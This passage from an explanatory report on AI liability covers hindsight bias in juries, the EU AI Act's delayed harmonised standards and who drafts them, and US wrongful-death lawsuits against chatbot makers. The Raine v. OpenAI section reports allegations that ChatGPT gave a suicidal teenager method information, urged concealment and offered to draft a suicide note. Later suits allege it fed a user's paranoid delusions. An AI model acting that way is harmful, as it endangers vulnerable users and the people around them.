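Neither telling people about hindsight bias nor paying them for accurate answers eliminates it. Making them explain in detail how events could have gone differently has reduced the bias somewhat. Kamin and Rachlinski therefore suggest a verdict form on which jurors would have to write out other possible outcomes. Researchers have since reported good results with a prompt given before the trial, which would be easier for courts to adopt.

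Courts may be too confident that jurors can manage without such help. In a 2023 case against the drug company Gilead, a federal judge let the company argue that hindsight can mislead but ruled that jurors needed no expert to explain it, according to Temple Law School's *I'm Not an Eye Doctor, But I'm Here to Help You with Your Hindsight*. The judge was probably right that jurors can understand the argument, but understanding it may not protect them from the bias. The students in the flood experiment could presumably understand it too, and hindsight still affected their judgments.

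A more direct approach would be to split the trial, so that one jury decides whether the precautions were adequate without hearing what happened, and another decides the rest. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt that this is practical, since jurors would guess from the trial itself that an accident had happened. Courts do often separate liability from damages, which can at least keep a jury from hearing how badly someone was hurt before it decides who was at fault.

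Courts can also exclude evidence. American federal courts do not let a plaintiff use later repairs to prove that the defendant was at fault, although the plaintiff may use them for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible. *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule*, a law review note, argues that this exception needs fixing. If a jury is shown an AI developer's safety patch as proof of feasibility, jurors are supposed to ignore it when considering fault, which is hard to do.

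Excluding evidence is even less effective when a judge decides the case alone, because the judge has to see the evidence to exclude it. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) describes an experiment in which judges took later repairs into account even after learning that the evidence was inadmissible.

The remaining option is to rely on a norm that existed before the harm. Rachlinski cites industry custom, safety regulations and customary medical practice. The accident cannot have influenced these norms, although it can still influence a jury's opinion of whether they were strict enough. This seems the most dependable remedy, but it can make people too cautious. English courts once protected trustees who chose investments from an approved list and made other trustees pay for any losses. At first the list contained only government bonds, so trustees tended to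 buy safe investments with poor returns. Parchomovsky and Stein's worry that custom discourages innovation also applies to a list of approved safeguards.

Rachlinski also warns that courts can overreact to hindsight bias. It is only one of many biases in a courtroom, and it usually favours plaintiffs, so correcting it alone could make trials unfair to them.

### What a committee can miss

People who decide in advance make mistakes too. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the students at the hearing may have underestimated the flood because it had not happened yet, an error they call foresight bias. Rachlinski notes that experts who design complicated systems, such as nuclear power plants, commonly fail to foresee how those systems can go wrong. A standards committee faces the same difficulty, and some of its members may also work for companies that would have to pay for the safeguard.

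In the earlier example, a biased jury that treats a probability of 0.1 as 0.4 makes companies spend $3 million to prevent an expected loss of $1 million, which wastes $2 million. A committee that makes the opposite mistake, treating 0.4 as 0.1, saves companies $3 million but leaves other people with an expected loss of $4 million, for a net loss of $1 million. The jury's mistake is more expensive in this example, but an unnecessary safeguard can never waste more than the $3 million it costs, whereas leaving out a necessary one can cost up to $7 million more than it saves. If the possible harm were $1 billion, underestimating the risk would be far worse than overestimating it. There is therefore a good case for accepting some exaggeration of the risk when the possible harm is very large.

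Civil engineers already do something like this deliberately. Rachlinski explains that they estimate how much support a building needs and then multiply it by a safety factor of between three and eight. If a committee multiplied its estimated probability of 0.1 by four, it would reach the biased juror's 0.4. The difference is that companies would know about the margin before they designed the product. A safety factor doesn't help with a hazard nobody has thought of, because there is no estimate to multiply. Cruise's engineers, for example, could not have fixed the articulated-bus problem this way.

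### Experiments with AI and automated cars

Mock-juror experiments on AI have mostly measured whom people blame, and have not compared judgements made before and after an accident. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards doctors who accepted. When it recommended unusual care, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected it and gave standard care. This is legally odd because most malpractice law protects doctors who follow custom. Every participant knew that the patient had come to harm, so the experiment cannot show how much of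 the blame was due to hindsight.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the bleed case, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had spotted the bleed, compared with 50 per cent if the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent.

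Participants knew that the AI's alert had been correct, which the radiologist could not have known at the time. When the researchers told them how often such alerts were false alarms, fewer blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed. So giving jurors the error rates that were available beforehand may work better than warning them about hindsight. To use those rates in court, a hospital would need to have recorded them before the lawsuit.

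In car crashes, how much people blame the machine depends heavily on whether there is also a human driver to blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries might therefore be too lenient about faulty automation. The *Benavides* jury did put two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but this is weak evidence because it is a single verdict and the driver had been reaching for his phone.

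The result can be the opposite when the car drives itself. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments about accidents that were another vehicle's fault. Participants still held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary one, because they found it easier to imagine the self-driving car doing something to avoid the crash. People might therefore judge a carmaker too leniently when an inattentive driver shares the blame, and too harshly when there is no driver.

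## The EU's standards for high-risk AI and who writes them

A standard can protect against hindsight bias only if it is written before the harm occurs. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, gives companies broad duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It relies on two private standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, to supply the details. Their joint committee missed two deadlines, which is partly why the EU has postponed the duties by a year or more. Campaigners complain that too many of the committee's members come from the industry it is writing rules for.

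### How a committee's text gains legal force

The high-risk category covers uses of AI that could seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps to decide who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. They must also make it appropriately accurate, though the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

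The EU has written product laws this way since 1985. Legislators agree on essential requirements, and standards bodies work out how to meet them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts by formally requesting a standard. Experts write a draft, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

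Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. The company doesn't have to defend its own reading of the law, and an authority that thinks the company has broken the law must show why. A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way, but this is riskier and sometimes more expensive. For example, makers of certain biometric systems can assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards, but otherwise they must pay a notified body to do it. For most other uses on the Act's list, including hiring and credit, providers assess themselves whether or not they have followed the standards.

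Developers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots cannot use this route yet. The Act offers them the same presumption, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for their models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that European Parliament Research keeps up to date. The Commission instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the presumption.

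### Two missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), in June 2021. The Commission sent its request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the experts started from a proposal that was still changing. After they missed the original deadline of April 2025, the Commission replaced the request and gave them until August 2025, which they also missed.

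About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The European Commission later reported that the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission had also ruled out relying on ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for managing AI, because it found that the standard rested on a different idea of risk. A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to other people.

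In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, aiming to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. National bodies normally vote on a draft after a public enquiry, then again on the revised text. Under the new measures, a draft that passes the first vote can go straight to publication, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. CEN and CENELEC also asked a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish the six most delayed drafts.

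So far the committee has completed one of the main standards, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other main drafts were still in development that month:

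| Draft | Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI before any of the standards had legal effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

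It was reasonable to wait, because without standards every company would have had to guess what "appropriately accurate" meant, and small companies would have had the most trouble recovering from a wrong guess. But job applicants and borrowers will go without the Act's protection for another 16 months. The delay also shows that a slow committee can hold up a law that elected politicians have already passed. Companies that dislike the Act's duties benefit from every month of disagreement, whether or not they cause it. No public evidence shows that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose.

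### What EN 18286 would change for a developer

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An engineer retrains the model on recent hiring decisions, sees that its overall accuracy has risen from 81 to 84 per cent, and releases it.

A company that follows EN 18286 needs a documented quality system. According to BSI, the British standards body, this system covers design, data, risk management, testing, technical documentation, monitoring after release and the control of changes. At such a company, the engineer would have to follow a written procedure that names the tests a new version must pass and the person who approves it.

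One of the tests might use the CVs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women whom experienced recruiters have judged to be qualified. The company has decided in advance that the shares of men and women shortlisted may differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The new version shortlists 700 of the men and 610 of the women, a gap of 9 points, so it fails despite its better overall accuracy. The engineer finds that the model marks people down for career breaks, which more of the women have taken. After retraining without that information, the model shortlists 690 men and 660 women, a gap of 3 points, so the company can release it, although its overall accuracy has fallen to 83 per cent. The company keeps both sets of results, a description of what changed in the data, and the name of whoever approved the release. It must also monitor how the software performs for customers. If a hospital starts using a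 model tested only on applicants for office jobs, the company may need to test it again.

The quality system would therefore have changed how the company trained the model. But the company chose the 5-point limit itself, and a rival with a 10-point limit could have released the first version and still followed EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's claim that EN 18286 "changes everything" is too strong.

The unfinished standards on bias, data and accuracy could leave companies less choice. The Commission reviews standards against a checklist that includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary decisions. The committee may still struggle to agree on a limit. Engineers can measure the gap between a system's results for men and women, but deciding how large a gap is acceptable is a judgement about fairness, which they have no special authority to make.

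### Who sits on JTC 21

This is why it matters more who sits on JTC 21 than who sits on a committee for an ordinary product such as ladders. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might look like a new challenge for standard-setting, and said that far more rights experts were taking part than in other product safety work.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its report *Bias Baked In* (2025) classed 55 per cent of the 143 people on JTC 21 as working for companies or consultancies, and only 9 per cent as representing civil society. The committee does not publish its members' employers, so the Observatory identified them from other information.

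The count probably gives a fair idea of who has time for this work. But it includes consultants under industry, although some advise governments or charities and few disclose their clients. A member who never speaks also counts as much as one who drafts half a standard. National standards bodies make the final decision, voting as countries, so a company cannot win just by sending more people.

The Commission cites a different result, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group working on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. It says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot check how many people answered, because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

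The two figures may not conflict. A committee of 100 people might have 40 company employees, 20 self-employed consultants and 40 people from universities, charities and government. Industry would have 60 per cent of the seats if the consultants counted as industry, but 40 per cent if they described themselves as independent. The disagreement could therefore be mostly about consultants, and publishing their clients would resolve much of it.

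The rules make it difficult to find out who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to leave the organisations involved. Their code of conduct asks participants not to reveal who said what outside the official minutes, or who that person works for, without consent. The only affiliation the committee's platform shows for an expert is the national body that appointed them. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the department responsible replied that it held no documents containing them. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, but even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers to their national standards bodies for details, because current projects are confidential.

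Some of this secrecy has ordinary explanations. Experts may compromise more easily if nobody will quote them, and the standards bodies earn money by selling the finished documents. But an outsider who suspects that a company weakened a requirement has no way to find out who proposed the change.

Taking part is also expensive. Suppose an organisation pays an expert €500 a day to work on standards one day a week for 45 weeks. That costs €22,500 a year, so one expert in each of five working groups would cost €112,500 before travel. A large AI company could easily afford this. For the trade union confederation, it would take nearly a third of the average €366,000 a year it receives from the EU for standards work in every field. Consumer and environmental groups receive €1.37 million and €833,000 respectively. The Commission reports that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but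 says that long projects and the expense of participating still hold them back.

The Commission and the standards bodies have a good answer to part of the criticism. People who build AI systems know which tests are possible and which a developer could easily cheat. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so a standard none of them can follow would be useless. Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to adopt rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider.

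Although that is a strong argument against banning industry experts, it does little to justify withholding their employers' names. Other interests are also represented. A body representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every group. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC reported that it had contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

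None of this proves regulatory capture or rules it out. A company with many seats has an opportunity to influence a standard, but showing that it succeeded would require a record of which requirements changed, who suggested the changes and why.

### Two committees that companies did manipulate

Two American companies have left that kind of record, because competitors sued them. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. A boiler can explode if its water runs low, so the code required a device that cuts off the fuel when that happens. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. In 1971 a small rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a version that had a time delay.

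A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking whether a device with a delay would meet the code. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who had helped draft it, and he wrote a reply implying that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply, which was on the society's letterhead, to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

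The Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law, although the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that the society had given its volunteers the power to speak in its name and was best placed to stop them from abusing that power. That rule gives standards bodies a financial reason to check their members' interests.

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with little change. Electricians ran wires through steel pipe, and Indian Head wanted the code to allow plastic. A panel of the National Fire Protection Association approved the proposal, which then needed a majority at the association's annual meeting in 1980. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel pipe for wiring, and other steel companies agreed to fill the meeting with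 people who would vote against it. They recruited 230 new members, including the wife of a sales director, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and travel. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

Allied Tube argued that it had only lobbied for a law, which American antitrust law generally permits. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had business interests in the result. The steel companies could present evidence that plastic pipe was dangerous, but they could not bias the process by filling the meeting with people who had a stake in excluding a competitor. They had done this without breaking the association's rules, which were too weak to prevent it.

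The same trick would be harder in JTC 21 because national bodies cast the votes on European standards, so buying individual memberships would achieve little. *Hydrolevel* is the more worrying precedent because it required only a few well-placed people and a process that nobody else was watching. The October 2025 measures bring JTC 21 closer to those conditions, since a small group finishes the drafts and the national bodies may vote only once. With a single vote and closed minutes, other people have fewer chances to notice a problem, though this doesn't suggest that anyone in the group is dishonest.

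Both cases also concerned companies trying to exclude a competitor, which gave the competitor a reason to sue. If AI companies agreed on a weak limit for bias, they would all benefit, and the harm would fall on job applicants, who would probably never hear of the agreement. Capture of that kind is less likely to reach a court, so the small number of proven cases is not very reassuring.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

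Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. She found that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more.

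In January 2025, the Commission told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. The European Ombudsman, in the letter that opened the inquiry, found this difficult to reconcile with recent court rulings. The Commission then acknowledged that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and look for problems but do not write the text.

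Anjinho also made several suggestions, encouraging the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. Her decision deserves weight because she had asked to inspect documents that the public cannot see, including the list of members and their affiliations. But she was judging the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. Clearing the Commission of maladministration does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced or that its drafts are strict enough.

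### What courts do with a harmonised standard

The rulings that Anjinho had in mind began with a building dispute in Dublin. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre there using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt for selling rock unfit for its purpose. The case involved a harmonised standard for such materials, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what legal effect the standard had.

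In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the goods were fit for sale under Irish contract law.

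If a company and a regulator disagree about what EN 18286 means, the Court of Justice can decide, and it need not adopt the interpretation of the committee that wrote it. If a customer sues the company, its presumption of conformity may not end the case.

If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, since citizens need to know the rules that protect them.

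The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect, so neither the draft nor the minutes of the meetings that produced it are part of EU law. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman observed that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes and lists of participants. The Commission is right about the legal status of a draft, but the public has most influence on a standard while it is still a draft. Once the Commission has published the reference to the standard, the main formal remedy is an objection by a member state or the European Parliament.

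### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also changes what injured people must prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It states that software is a product, which American courts have yet to settle. The injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but several presumptions can help them do so.

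Suppose a lift uses AI to decide whether its doorway is clear, and the doors close on a passenger's arm and break it. The passenger can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its test records. The court presumes that the lift was defective if the manufacturer does not comply with the order, if the lift did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the system is so complex that proving a defect is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the court can presume a defect once the passenger shows that one was likely. A similar rule covers causation. The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

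These rules address one of the hardest problems for people harmed by AI, which is that the evidence is on the company's computers. They also make the records required under EN 18286 more important. A manufacturer that logged its tests can use the logs to answer the passenger's claim, although they might also show that it knew about the fault.

Following a harmonised standard helps the manufacturer because the lift is then presumed to meet the law's requirements, which makes it harder for the passenger to prove that the lift didn't meet them. But the passenger can instead rely on the obvious malfunction of the doors closing on an arm. The Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if legal requirements caused the defect, though following a harmonised standard would probably not qualify because it is voluntary.

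Because of the delay to the AI Act, its high-risk duties will not apply to lifts until August 2028, and a breach of them cannot support a presumption before that date. In the meantime, the passenger would have to rely on older lift safety rules or on one of the other presumptions.

The Directive would do little for the job applicants in the earlier example. It provides compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not for being unfairly rejected. An applicant would have to sue under discrimination law. Product liability will therefore not correct a weak standard for many of the rights the AI Act is meant to protect, and those rights depend a good deal on the committee writing a good one.

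### The Commission's plan to change the system

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a law on standard-setting that aims to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines and could allow other organisations to contribute when a need is urgent or very specialised. Companies could use unfinished results to help show that they comply. The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may write "common specifications", its substitute for a missing standard. The AI Act already allows these, but the Commission had no plans to use them for AI when it answered the Ombudsman in February 2026.

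The proposal also responds to the complaints about openness. It would strengthen the duties of European and national standards bodies to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and it would add new transparency requirements. Standards that support EU law would be free for anyone to read in dedicated repositories, as the 2024 ruling implies. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology.

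Some of these aims conflict. Small charities need time to read a draft, consult their members and find someone to attend the meetings, so a faster process could favour companies with full-time standards staff. Free access will reduce the standards bodies' income from sales, and if they charge participants more to make up the loss, small charities will find it harder to take part. More public funding would help with both problems.

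Common specifications are useful as a threat, because a committee has less reason to stall if it knows the Commission can replace its work. Using them would also make the Commission, an accountable institution, responsible for the most political choices, such as how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. The Commission would still need advice from people who build AI systems, and companies would lobby its officials instead of sitting on the committee.

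Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to examine the proposal, and they may change it. It would probably come too late for the first AI standards anyway. Even on the four-year timetable the Commission wants, a standard requested in May 2023 would be ready in May 2027, leaving companies about seven months to adapt before the first high-risk duties apply.

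## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths and the behaviour companies train

The EU has no harmonised standard for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. In the United States, bereaved families have asked courts to decide how a chatbot should respond to someone who talks about suicide. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by late October 2026 (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*), but the companies have changed how their chatbots treat minors and people in distress, sometimes within days of a lawsuit.

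### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company. She alleged that the app's defective design had caused her son's death.

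The defendants asked a federal judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims continue. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions" within it. She counted the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools as such defects. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech.

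The law professor Eric Goldman thinks Conway was wrong on both points. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that missing age checks can't be a defect, because the First Amendment forbids the government to require them. That argument now looks too broad, because a month after Conway's ruling the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. His objection to separating design from expression is stronger, because although an age check is easy to separate from a conversation, an affectionate reply that encourages a suicidal boy is both an expression and a result of the design.

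Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the app. Goldman fears that this could make any developer liable for whatever other companies build with its model, and lead developers to stop supplying those companies. DuPont left the implant market for a similar reason. But Google's alleged role went well beyond an ordinary supplier's. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google helped integrate it into the app.

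No higher court reviewed these rulings. The free-speech group FIRE notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms the docket does not show. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, and Garcia formally ended the case on 15 October. Anyone with an unsettled claim may now collect little, which is the problem Shavell identified with relying on liability when a company cannot pay.

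### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that the company was negligent in both the design and the failure to warn.

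According to Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his chats and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources. But in the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that it also gave him information about methods, urged him not to leave a sign that his family might notice, and offered to draft a suicide note.

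The amended complaint accuses OpenAI of deliberately weakening its safeguards. TIME reported that the family will therefore have to prove that the company knew of the risks and disregarded them. This is harder to prove than carelessness, but it could support punitive damages, which made up most of the award in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). TechSpot reported that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, because its terms forbid users to seek advice on suicide. The company added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family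 had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, but a death can have more than one cause. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they show that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected a danger and carried on, much as Tesla's did with a driver who had 23 strikeouts. The argument from the terms of use seems weak. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable.

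Under AB 316, a California law, a company can no longer escape liability simply by arguing that its AI system acted autonomously (Yao, 2026, *Acting with AI*).

### The behavioural specification as evidence

A company's own documents can show a jury what it knew and what it considered safe. For chatbots, the most important is often the behavioural specification, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec. The Raines' lawyers quote three successive sets of rules on self-harm:

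| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse inappropriate content, including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources; do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | Take extra care, try to prevent imminent harm, and do not encourage or enable self-harm; still never change or quit the conversation |

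Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI dropped a clear refusal rule five days before it launched GPT-4o, to keep people talking, and that in February 2025 it left self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

The lawyers overstate the first change. They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text they quote covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A user who says they feel suicidal is not clearly asking for such content. There is also a legitimate reason to continue the conversation, since someone who gets a flat refusal may stop looking for help. OpenAI's internal drafts and messages would be the best evidence of whether it acted for that reason or to increase engagement.

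The timing alone does not prove that the February version led Adam to use ChatGPT more. Editing a specification does not change a model until the developer trains the model on the new rules, so the family would need training records to show when that version affected ChatGPT. Adam might also have used it more because his condition was getting worse.

The family could separately argue that, if the chats happened as they allege, ChatGPT broke even the February 2025 rule, because offering to draft a suicide note plainly encourages self-harm. That could be evidence of negligence, and it might even support a manufacturing defect claim. Such a claim failed in *Benavides*, but OpenAI has published how it intends ChatGPT to behave, so a departure from the design would be easier to show. OpenAI could answer that the Model Spec is a goal, and that no developer can make a model follow a specification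 every time. Its public statement on the lawsuit does not mention the Model Spec.

OpenAI's test results are also likely to come up in court. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on a self-harm test with one prompt per conversation. It scored 73.5 per cent in later tests with several turns. The longer tests may also have used harder questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A jury will want to know when the company first learned this.

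If specifications become evidence against the companies that write them, developers may be tempted to make them vague or keep them private. Carmakers have avoided committing publicly to safety standards for much the same reason. But a developer without a clear specification would have little evidence to show a jury that it had considered the problem.

### The later suits

In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated suits. The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If OpenAI wins that argument,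 it will escape strict product liability, but the families can still try to prove negligence.

Some victims were not the chatbot's users. In August 2025 a Connecticut man killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified the son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her. OpenAI can't blame Adams for misusing ChatGPT, and she had no chance to bargain for a safer version.

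A woman suing over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Some states require therapists to protect people their patients threaten, following a 1976 California case. A chatbot company does not have a therapist's relationship with each user, but its software may process the same kinds of threats.

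Courts can also order a specific change before anyone has proved liability. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended for about three weeks, until a further hearing, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

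States have begun to sue too. Moen lists a suit that Florida filed against OpenAI in June 2026 and suits that at least six more states filed on 14 October, all under consumer-protection law. None had produced a ruling by late October. Such suits usually depend on whether a company misled or mistreated its customers, so a state may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

Companies have reason to take the risk of a trial seriously. In March 2026, social media companies lost cases in New Mexico and California state courts over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

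### What the companies changed

Character Technologies and OpenAI made most of their changes while they faced lawsuits, official inquiries and new laws:

| Date | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Character.AI adds a suicide-helpline message and announces new protections for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas parents sue Character Technologies | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s |
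| August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI promises better safeguards in long conversations |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry; Garcia and Adam's father testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
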